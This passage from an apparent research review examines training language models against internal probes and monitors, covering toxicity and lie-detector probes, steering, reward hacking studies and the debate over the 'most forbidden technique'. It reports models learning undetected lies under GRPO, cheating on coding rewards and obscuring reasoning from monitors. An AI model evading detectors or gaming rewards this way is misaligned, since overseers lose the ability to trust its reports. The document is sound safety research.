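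| Fresh probes of several kinds at every layer | Remaining lies can still be detected | Those probes can no longer read dishonesty |
| Data from other sources | The result extends beyond the training examples | The adapter learned something peculiar to those examples |
| Behaviour | The model answers more honestly | The adapter missed its aim, whatever the probes show |
| Causal intervention | The honest answers depend on the new representation | Some other change produced them |
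| Unrelated concepts and abilities | The change is specific | General damage may explain part of the result |

The third row is reversed for erasure, so it was a failure that Elazar and Goldberg could still recover the attributes, but a success that dishonesty was still readable in the September 2026 study. For both goals, the experimenter needs to use linear and non-linear probes, and to check every layer because the adapter may have moved the concept.

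The last test measures what the change makes worse, so it is needed alongside all the others. Someone who cares only about the model's answers could otherwise stop after testing behaviour. The causal test is needed to support the further claim that the new representation is responsible for those answers.

### Toxicity: supervised and preference training

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* applied several of these tests to Gemma 3 1B. The researchers chose a version without alignment training because the instruction-tuned version rarely gave toxic replies. They prompted it with toxic comments from Civil Comments, a collection of about two million online comments. Each probe was a logistic regression fitted on the layer-20 activations of 500 replies, averaged over each reply.

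One of the two ways the researchers used the probes was to choose pairs for preference training. The model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 prompts. The researchers took the reply with the lowest probe score as the preferred answer and the one with the highest as the rejected answer, then trained a LoRA adapter on these pairs with DPO. No gradient passed through the probe, because they used it only to choose the pairs. For comparison, they also chose pairs with a classifier that reads the text.

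In supervised training, the model learned to imitate 10,000 toxic comments, and the loss included a frozen probe's estimate of toxicity. Here the gradient did pass through the probe. The goal was to let a model learn from unfiltered text without becoming as toxic as the text.

Each method used either one probe or ten. Afterwards, the researchers measured AUROC for the training probes, for two held-out probes, and for two probes retrained from scratch on the adapted model. The original model gave toxic replies to 22–23% of prompts.

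| Training | Toxic replies | Training probes | Held-out probes | Retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference, text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preference, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Preference, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Supervised, no probe | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Supervised, one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Supervised, ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

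Preference training roughly halved toxicity with the text classifier and did slightly less well with probes. The researchers expected the classifier to do better because toxicity is visible in the text. They chose toxicity as a convenient test case and hope that probes will be more useful for properties like deception, which are harder to judge from outputs.

The supervised result is much weaker, and there is little evidence that the probe penalty had any effect. The researchers warn that their measurements are noisy and that they trained with only one random seed. Each toxicity rate comes from 100 prompts, so the difference between 38% and 35% is three replies, with a standard error of nearly 7 points. In an appendix, what appear to be the same two settings gave 40% and 37%. The researchers also varied the penalty's weight from 1 to 1,000 there, and toxicity didn't fall steadily as the weight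 increased.

The most surprising result is that toxicity stayed easier to detect after preference training that used probes than after training that used the text classifier. The researchers suggest that learning from probe-chosen pairs favors keeping the features that separate them. That is possible, but the small number of toxic replies could also explain much of the gap. If the AUROCs came from the same 100 replies, only about 11 replies in the classifier run were toxic, and the AUROC of 0.770 would have a standard error of about 0.09.

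The evidence for using many probes is also mixed. The ten probes differed considerably, with an average cosine similarity of 0.25 between their weight vectors. In preference training, using all ten raised the held-out AUROC from 0.938 to 0.994, but in supervised training it made no consistent difference. The researchers conclude that an ensemble is mostly unnecessary if a probe can be retrained afterwards.

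They also acknowledge that none of these measurements can show whether a model with a low toxicity rate and a high AUROC has stopped processing prompts in a toxic way, or still does so and writes something milder.

### Making lies easier to detect

*Inverting the Most Forbidden Technique*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an adapter trained to make Llama 3.1 8B represent deception more clearly, so that a probe could detect its lies more easily. The objective did not include making the model lie less.

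The author first fitted a linear probe on role-playing scenarios that gave the model a reason to lie. GPT-4 judged which replies were deceptive. The probe worked well on role-playing examples left out of the fitting and on factual statements that followed an instruction to be dishonest. It worked reasonably well on a second set of lying scenarios, but it was not useful on a simulation in which the model makes an illegal trade and then has to report on it.

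The author then trained a rank-64 LoRA adapter on the role-playing examples used to fit the probe. The loss was a weighted sum of the probe's classification loss and a KL penalty. The classification loss fell as honest and deceptive replies moved further onto their correct sides of the probe's boundary, so the adapter was trained to make them easier for the probe to separate. In earlier runs without the KL penalty, the model quickly lost the ability to write coherent text.

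The probe improved on held-out role-playing examples, so it didn't simply memorise the training data, but it got worse at detecting deception elicited in other ways. The author thinks the adapter may have strengthened either a pattern that happens to mark deception throughout the role-playing data or a real but narrow aspect of deception that is rare elsewhere, and gives odds of 5 to 1 in favour of the first.

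Lowering the rank helped the probe transfer to the other data, though never as well as before fine-tuning. Rank 32 was roughly the best compromise, where the probe transferred better and kept its improvement on role-playing. Starting from a probe fitted on the factual statements gave similar or slightly worse results.

The author used only one model and did not test other probes or layers on the adapted model. We therefore don't know whether the adapter changed how the model represents deception in general or only how its activations line up with this probe. One reader proposed a good control, training the adapter against a probe fixed to a random direction. If that worked equally well on role-playing, the original result would show little more than that an adapter can write a label along any given direction.

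### Why a readable concept may not be used

A probe has its own weights, which may not resemble those of the network's later layers. Suppose the later layers respond to an activation h only through u·h, while a probe computes w·h, and w is perpendicular to u. An adapter that adds a multiple of w to h can then raise or lower the probe's score by any amount without affecting the network's output.

The same problem arises in real networks, even though they respond to many directions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that a representation can contain information that is left over from earlier processing and is not used by any later computation.

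### Removing a concept

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) introduced the standard test of whether a network uses a concept. They checked that a probe could read a grammatical property from BERT's activations, removed the directions that linear probes used to read it, and measured how well BERT still predicted words.

Probes predicted with 85% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. Yet removing this information barely changed word prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Removing a word's part of speech lowered it from 94.1% to 61.9%. Both properties were readable, but only part of speech seems to have mattered at that point in the network.

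Any damage to the activations could lower accuracy, so the test needs two controls. One removes the same number of random directions, which in the part-of-speech case lowered accuracy only to 89.7%. The other gives the correct labels back to the network and retrains its output layer. If accuracy doesn't recover, the removal must have destroyed something besides the property.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) shows that the choice of removal method can change the conclusion. For a finer classification of parts of speech, the original method needed 765 projections and reduced word prediction accuracy to 14.6%. The same number of random projections reduced it further, to 4.9%, so the drop was no evidence that BERT used the property. LEACE needed only 45 projections and reduced accuracy to 71.0%, compared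 with 94.0% for random projections, which is good evidence that BERT did use the property.

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) scores an intervention by the harmonic mean of its completeness, which measures how fully it changes the target concept, and its selectivity, which measures how well it leaves other concepts alone. An intervention with a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.3 therefore scores 0.45, and one that changes nothing scores 0 despite being perfectly selective.

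### Swapping activations

Researchers can also use activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the network into another. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, did this with an image network trained to count shapes. The network has a vector for each patch of the image and a separate summary token. It uses the summary token to produce the final count.

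In one test, Huang and Chang ran the network on an image with two objects and on a copy with one of them removed. They copied the middle-layer activation of the patch showing the remaining object from the two-object run into the one-object run. The predicted count changed from 1 to 2, although the patch showed the same object in both images. Linear probes could barely decode the count from such patches in the middle layers. In the final layers, probes decoded it from object patches with over 90% accuracy, but swapping those patches no longer changed the predicted count.

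Together with the results for the summary token, this gives an example of every combination:

| | Swapping changes the count | Swapping has no effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Count is readable** | Summary token, final layers | Object patches, final layers |
| **Count is barely readable** | Object patches, middle layers | Summary token, early layers |

An adapter meant to install honesty should produce a representation in the top left cell. In the top right, every probe would give the desired result, but the model's answers wouldn't depend on what the probes detect. An adapter meant to erase gender should produce a representation in the bottom right. The bottom left would be the worst outcome for erasure, because the network would still use gender even though an audit with probes found nothing.

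If a swap has no effect, that result applies only to the layer and position swapped. In the middle layers, the count could already be read from the summary token, but swapping the token there did nothing, perhaps because later layers were still writing the count into it.

An experimenter could apply the same technique to adapters by running the original and adapted models on the same text and copying the adapted model's activations into the original at one layer. If the original then answered more honestly, the changed activations at that layer would be enough to produce the effect. Removing the concept's direction from the adapted model would test whether they are also necessary.

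An experiment in *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) shows why the probe's score can't replace a measure of behaviour in such tests. The researchers told Gemma 2 9B to answer deceptively about whether statements were true. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation into a small number of learned features, to remove different sets of 16 features. Removing the features most aligned with a truth probe changed the probe's output by 16% and the model's answer on 6% of statements. Removing features that also ranked highly for their influence on the model's answer changed the probe's output by only 5%, but the answer on 12% of statements. Removing random features changed about 1% of answers.

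Intervening on the representation changed some of the model's answers but didn't make it more honest. In a test on 800 statements, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. So an effect on the output isn't enough to show that a representation represents truth.

### Good detectors can be poor controls

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared detection and control on a much larger scale, with 500 concepts and two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models. For detection, each method had to identify text that contained the concept. For control, a judge model gave each steered response separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes it zero.

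| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Control (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between class means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The first three methods were equally good at detection, within statistical error. But ReFT-r1, which learns one direction for both tasks, scored more than five times as high for control as the linear probe. The sparse autoencoder was a far worse detector than the probe but controlled the model slightly better. Its score may understate what the technique can do. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) got results close to LoRA's by choosing and labelling features differently, though prompting was still ahead.

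The direction that best detects a concept can be a poor one for steering. Suppose one coordinate of the activation is the concept plus noise, and a second coordinate is the same noise alone. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, so its direction is (1, −1). The concept changes only the first coordinate, so the difference between the class means points along (1, 0). Steering along the probe's direction would also change the second coordinate, which doesn't depend on the concept.

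In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested a range of directions between these two extremes in three language models. They compared the directions at strengths chosen to disturb the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount. For truthfulness, the best probe direction had 21–64% of the effect of the difference in means. For sentiment, the two had about the same effect, so the gap depends on the concept.

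A direction can detect a concept perfectly and still fail to control the model's behavior. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) found that linear probes could separate questions about real and invented entities in Gemma 2 2B with an AUROC of 1.000. Adding the difference between the two groups' mean activations, which separated the questions just as well, made the model invent more answers instead of declining.

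These are all steering experiments, and an adapter can do much more than add one direction. But they are another reason not to choose a discriminator by its AUROC alone.

### Effects on everything else

An adapter that changes the target behaviour may change others too. *SteeringSafety* (2025) measures this for steering by steering one safety-related behaviour, such as bias or hallucination, and testing all the others. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, use 15 measures, including measures of language quality, knowledge, mathematics, refusals, bias and truthfulness.

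Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models. Methods with stronger effects on the target generally had larger side effects, and no steering method had a stronger effect than prompting without also having worse side effects. When they tested methods built from English examples on prompts in four other languages, the smaller model usually still expressed the concept, but 11 of 13 methods reduced the relevance of its answers to the instruction more than they did in English. Testing for side effects only on familiar prompts could therefore miss much of the damage.

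### A minimal test protocol

The number of test prompts limits what any of these comparisons can show. For a rate of 50% measured on 100 prompts, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.098

or about 10 percentage points either way. For the difference between two models tested on separate sets of 100 prompts, it is about 14 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points near 50%, each model needs about 390 prompts. Using the same prompts for both models usually reduces this number. Rare failures need large samples too, because a model that gives no broken replies in 100 attempts could still have a true failure rate of 3%.

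With 100 test examples per class, a probe that guesses at random will have an AUROC between about 0.42 and 0.58 in 95% of tests, so a score of 0.55 isn't enough to show that a trace of an erased concept remains.

Testing on more prompts doesn't reduce the uncertainty caused by differences between training runs. If results across seeds are roughly normally distributed, the 95% margin of error on their mean is about 2.5 standard deviations with three seeds and 1.2 with five. Five is a sensible minimum, since the two extra seeds roughly halve the margin.

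A small but adequate study would do the following:

1. State whether the aim is to install, reduce or erase the concept, and which result would count as failure. Keep separate data for fitting probes, choosing the training step and final testing.
2. Train with five seeds. Use the same number of seeds for three controls: a frozen discriminator, randomly assigned labels, and a discriminator fixed to a random direction. Also test the original model with a prompt that simply asks for the behaviour.
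3. Fit fresh linear and small non-linear probes at every layer of the original and adapted models. Test them on at least 500 examples per class, including examples from a source that played no part in training.
4. Collect replies to at least 400 prompts that call for the behaviour and 400 that don't. Count refusals, evasions and incoherent replies separately, and have people check a sample of the automatic judge's decisions.
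5. Remove the concept's direction from the adapted model, and swap activations between the adapted and original models. Repeat both with random directions or unrelated activations that change the network's state by the same amount.
6. Measure general knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and a few neighbouring concepts, with enough questions to detect the largest loss that would be acceptable.
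7. Report every seed, including those that failed, with margins of error for both prompts and training runs.

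## When a detector used in training can still be trusted

*The Most Forbidden Technique* (Mowshowitz, 2025) argues that developers who train a model against a detector of its internal workings will no longer be able to rely on that detector. Mowshowitz's rule is to train only on the model's output (X), never on the process that produced it (M) or the tool for analysing that process (T). Training on T rewards the model for defeating T, and developers then get no warning when they most need one.

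*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* defends the practice under some conditions but grants that it deserves its bad reputation. It quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2022 version of the objection that optimising against a detector of bad thoughts favours both better thoughts and bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

Mowshowitz was responding to an OpenAI experiment on chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. Penalising reasoning that revealed cheating helped at first. With more training, the model still cheated fairly often, but the monitor no longer detected it. This is good evidence about written reasoning, but it applies to activations only by analogy.

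The objection doesn't depend on gradients. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* compares the process to natural selection. Suppose a model has 100 bad habits and a detector finds 90 of them. If the developer trains those away, the detector finds none of the 10 that remain. The model behaves much better, but the detector's hit rate has fallen from 90% to zero. If later training adds another 100 bad habits and the developer repeats the process, the model ends up with 20, and the detector still finds none of them.

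### The replies

Nanda (2026) replies in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* that all training optimises some proxy for what the developer wants. Whether activations are a worse proxy than behaviour is an empirical question. Some goals, such as having a model act for the right reasons, may be easier to specify with activations. Nanda adds that developers may not have much to lose yet, because no existing lie detector is good enough to trust.

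Nanda points out that training tends to find the easiest way to lower the loss. The detector has to be extremely robust if a model can do well on a task only by defeating it. If the model could also do well by behaving as intended, defeating the detector only has to be harder than giving up the bad behaviour.

The risk therefore depends on what the detector measures. A model can easily lose a superficial correlate of lying and still lie, but a feature it needs in order to lie would be harder to hide. Intervening on the activations can help tell these cases apart.

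One commenter on Nanda's post thought this missed the main issue, which is having a detector that wasn't used in training. A developer who trains on behaviour can still check the chain of thought and then the activations, but one who trains on the activations has no further check if the bad behaviour seems to disappear.

### Three routes into training

A detector's output can enter training as a differentiable loss, as a reward, or as a label on preference data. To see how the first two differ, let π(y) be the probability that the model writes response y, and let R(y, θ) be the detector's score for that response when the adapter has weights θ. The average score is the sum of π(y)R(y, θ) over all responses. By the product rule, its gradient with respect to θ is

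E[R(y, θ) · ∇log π(y)] + E[∇R(y, θ)]

The first term changes which responses the model writes. The second changes the activations that the model produces for a given response.

Training with a differentiable loss, as in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, holds each completion fixed, so it uses only the second term. The gradient of the loss gives the exact direction in activation space that lowers the score, so this method puts the most direct pressure on the representation.

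Reinforcement learning normally uses only the first term. The model writes several responses, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to write the ones that scored well. The scores don't directly tell it how to change its activations. If the detector reads a frozen copy of the model, as in the rerun by Fel and colleagues, R doesn't depend on θ, so the second term is zero.

With preference labels, the detector helps determine which of two responses counts as better and is not used after that. DPO trains on those fixed pairs. Other methods first train a reward model to predict the labels, then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

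Reward models make the objection seem less absolute. Another commenter on Nanda's post pointed out that a reward model with a linear output is basically a probe on the last layer, and developers have trained with reward models for years. Reward models are usually separate from the model being trained, though, so they are closer to a probe on a frozen copy than to a probe on the model itself.

### Lie detectors as a source of labels

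In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with background facts, a truthful answer and an answer that contradicts the facts. In one question, an app's internal log records that it recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. They fitted a linear probe on 5% of the data, using the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, and used the probe to help label the rest.

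They assumed that human labellers prefer a lie to the truth unless the detector alerts them. A truthful answer was worth 1, an undetected lie 2 and a detected lie −1. If the detector catches a fraction t of lies and the model can't tell which, lying earns an average of

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

This is more than 1 only when t is below one third, so a detector that caught half of all lies should have been enough to make honesty the better policy.

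It wasn't enough under GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which the model writes a group of responses to each prompt and learns from those that score above the group's average. When the detector caught less than about 70% of lies, more than 85% of the trained model's responses were deceptive. Nearly all of them got past the detector used in training, so the model had learned to produce the kinds of lie that the detector misses. These are the rates for three of the trained models:

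| Training method | Lies the detector caught | Deceptive responses after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

Each rate comes from 100 prompts, and the language model that judged deception agreed with human labels 91% of the time. The difference between 8% and 15% is therefore too small to interpret, but 93% is clearly higher than both.

A probe threshold that flagged about 1 in 1,000 truthful responses caught 68% of lies, while one that flagged 1 in 100 caught 91%. A developer who sets a strict threshold to avoid false alarms could therefore end up with a deceptive model, even though a looser threshold on the same probe would have produced a mostly honest one.

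The KL anchor also made a large difference with the 68% detector. About 90% of responses were undetected lies when the anchor's weight β was below 0.05, and the rate of deception fell towards zero as β increased. With the 91% detector, β mattered much less. The anchor helped because the reference model was fairly honest, so anchoring a model to a dishonest reference would presumably preserve the dishonesty.

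DPO produced deception rates below 25% at realistic levels of detector accuracy, and β made no significant difference. Cundy and Gleave attribute this to DPO's lack of exploration, since the model never tries new responses to learn which ones succeed. But DPO may simply have optimised less. By the paper's formula, labellers prefer an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time and a detected lie 12% of the time (the text gives 5%, which doesn't match the stated rewards). With the 82% detector, labellers would therefore prefer the lie in about 23% of pairs. A model that lied 15% of the time had learned neither to exploit the detector nor to be fully honest.

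A more accurate reward model generally led to more deception at the same level of detector accuracy, probably because it reproduced the detector's mistakes more closely. Other developers therefore can't adopt the 70% figure as a safety threshold. Cundy and Gleave expect larger models to learn a detector's mistakes from fewer examples, which would raise the accuracy required, but they found no clear trend between one and eight billion weights.

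### Rewards from the model under training

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* shows that a detector's accuracy before training can be a poor guide to how well it prevents cheating during training. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a flaw that let the model collect the reward without solving them. They compared real detectors with simulated ones, made by randomly reversing some of the correct verdicts. Simulated detectors with 70% and 90% accuracy prevented cheating at least as well as real ones that had been equally or more accurate before training.

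A model can't learn to exploit random mistakes. With the 90% simulated detector, cheating received an average reward of 0.8, less than the reward of about 1.25 for an honest attempt. But real detectors make systematic mistakes, and a model that discovers them can get far more reward than the average. This is also why the 2 − 3t calculation failed to predict what happened under GRPO.

The probes in this study read the activations of the model being trained. To check whether training had changed those activations, the researchers scored the same text using activations from the trained model and from the original. The trained model's scores were 0.24 lower on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and this shift appeared only after cheating had become common. The researchers contrast their result with *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque and colleagues, 2026) and conclude that an ordinary reward penalty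 can change a model's representations even when no gradient passes through the probe.

The researchers also fitted a probe on examples of cheating from three earlier training runs. When they repeated those runs with a penalty from the new probe, the model never started cheating and its scores didn't change. In seven runs with the data in a different order, the probe still suppressed cheating, but the scores fell by 0.32.

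Larger and more frequent penalties reduced cheating (r = −0.65) but were weakly associated with a larger shift in scores (r = −0.24). At the strongest setting, the model collapsed into giving only wrong answers in 40% of runs. When the detector was a probe, removing flagged responses from the training data instead of penalising them prevented the shift completely, but the model could still learn to cheat in ways the probe had missed from the start.

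### Rewards from a frozen copy

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to make Gemma 3 12B hallucinate less. One pair of probes finds factual claims in a long answer and estimates which are false. The model then chooses whether to keep, retract or correct each suspect claim, and a second pair of probes scores its retractions and corrections. During training, the scoring probes run on a frozen copy of the original model.

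The headline result is a 58% reduction in hallucinations, but most of it came from the correction system, not from a change in how the model normally writes:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model hallucinates less in ordinary answers | 10 |
| Corrections inserted in the text make the rest of the answer more accurate | 35 |
| Corrections fix or retract the false claims themselves | 13 |

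The untrained model, with the same monitoring and inserted corrections, already achieved a reduction of about 31%. The trained model made 63.4 factual claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it didn't improve by saying less. Its scores on standard benchmarks barely changed, apart from a two-point drop on MMLU.

The probes also remained useful. When the researchers used the scoring probes to choose the best of 32 proposed corrections, they got almost the same success rate from the trained model's activations as from the frozen copy's, though they ran this comparison with only one seed. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, supplied both the probes' training labels and the final assessment, so mistakes it made consistently would not show up in the results. The researchers did check some of its verdicts by hand.

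Prasad and colleagues conclude that in this case the intended behaviour was easier for the model to learn than defeating the probes, but they warn that further optimisation might change this. With their approach, computing the rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 with Gemini.

*Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) also used a probe on a frozen model, in this case to reward a model for writing useful training tasks. It found that an accurate, well-calibrated probe can still be useless as a reward if it gives nearly the same score to everything the current model writes.

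### Which conditions favoured honesty

| Condition | Went with the intended behaviour | Went with evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Detector accuracy | Catching over 90% of lies | Catching under about 70%, with GRPO |
| Type of mistake | Random | Systematic |
| Regularisation | Strong anchor to an honest model | Weak anchor |
| Exploration | Fixed pairs of responses (DPO) | Search for high-scoring responses (GRPO) |
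| Where the detector reads | A frozen copy, with an accurate detector | The model under training |

The evidence for the last row is the weakest, because these studies didn't compare the two arrangements with everything else held the same. Using a frozen copy is also not enough. Cundy and Gleave's detector read the original model's activations, and GRPO still produced a model that lied 93% of the time. The model can still write text that the detector misjudges, and the only remedy is a detector with fewer systematic mistakes.

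### Whether refitting answers the objection

Fresh probes could detect harmfulness and dishonesty almost as well after training against refitted probes as before it. This result answers the strongest form of the objection, at least for those two concepts and that amount of training.

Nanda had expected regular refitting to be more dangerous than a frozen probe. A model trained against a frozen probe only has to change that probe's output, so a new probe will probably still work afterwards. Repeated refitting pushes the model toward representing the concept in a way that no probe can read. The results so far are more encouraging than this argument suggests, but the runs were short, and Nanda's concern is about longer ones.

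The bigger limitation is that refitting needs labels. The September 2026 study used the same labelled completions for every refit. Its fresh probes therefore show that the trained model still distinguishes harmful from benign examples of the kinds in the study's datasets, but not that a probe would detect a new kind of harmful behaviour that the model developed during training.

In the reward hacking study, a model wrote short biographies, and a probe for invented facts caught 68% of the cases in its own training data but only about 30% of those that emerged during reinforcement learning. Refitting the probe on its original examples would not have added the cases it missed. Even with an improved training setup, penalties or filtering based on probes reduced hallucination by only 9 percentage points.

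Wrong labels are worse than missing ones. Suppose annotators recognise every crude lie but mark every subtle lie as honest. A refitted probe could reach an AUROC of 1 on their labels, and training against it would teach the model to replace crude lies with subtle ones. Each refit would reproduce the annotators' mistake, and so would a fresh probe fitted on the same labels at the end.

Refitting is therefore most useful for concepts that people can label reliably, such as openly harmful instructions. It helps least with hidden goals and new forms of deception, because developers have no trustworthy examples of them to fit a detector on, though these are the cases where they most want one.

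### Keeping some detectors for auditing

One compromise is to train with some detectors and reserve others for auditing. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* suggests using tools that need little compute during training, because they have to run constantly, and more compute-intensive ones for a thorough examination before release. The latter could include activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Goodfire develops interpretability tools and wants to use them in training, so it has a stake in this proposal. It describes the available solutions as hypothetical and admits that the tools may rely on the same assumptions about how models represent concepts. If so, a change that defeats one tool could defeat others.

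There is already some evidence that detectors share weaknesses, though it comes from language models that judge text. In the reward hacking study, accuracy fell by 43% for the judge used in training and by 34%, 33% and 30% for three judges not used in training. The estimates are imprecise, but most of the loss seems to have carried over to the other judges. This is a hard test for reserved detectors because all four judges used the same prompt and read the same text. Detectors that work in very different ways might do better.

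A detector can become less accurate even when it is left out of training. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that training only on a model's final outputs can make its written reasoning less informative to a monitor. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) reported a better result for a probe that estimated whether a problem's answer could be derived and was never trained against. In ten runs where reinforcement learning taught a model to bluff, the probe still ranked problems well, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. But its average score for underivable problems had risen above zero, the threshold for classifying a problem as derivable. An auditor who kept that threshold would have misclassified many of them.

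This suggests that auditors should choose a new threshold for each model, which again requires some reliable labels. They should also examine the scores themselves. In Cundy and Gleave's most deceptive model, most lies scored below the detector's threshold, but many of these still scored well above truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught them but also flagged more truthful answers.

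A reserved detector also becomes part of the training process if developers keep changing the model until it passes. Suppose a training method always produces dishonest models, and an audit catches each one with a probability of 90%, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of ten models passes is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65

A developer who tests models against a reserved detector and releases the first one that passes would probably have one to release within ten attempts. Developers should therefore limit how often they use the detector, report how many versions failed, and investigate the training method when a version fails.

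The best way to test a reserved detector is to use a different detector to train a model whose misbehaviour researchers can measure directly, then see how much accuracy the reserved one loses. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* proposes a stricter safeguard, which is that developers should run their evaluations on the version of the model from before any such training and trust the new version no more than the old one. The older version is worth keeping for comparison, but testing it can't reveal problems that the later training introduced.
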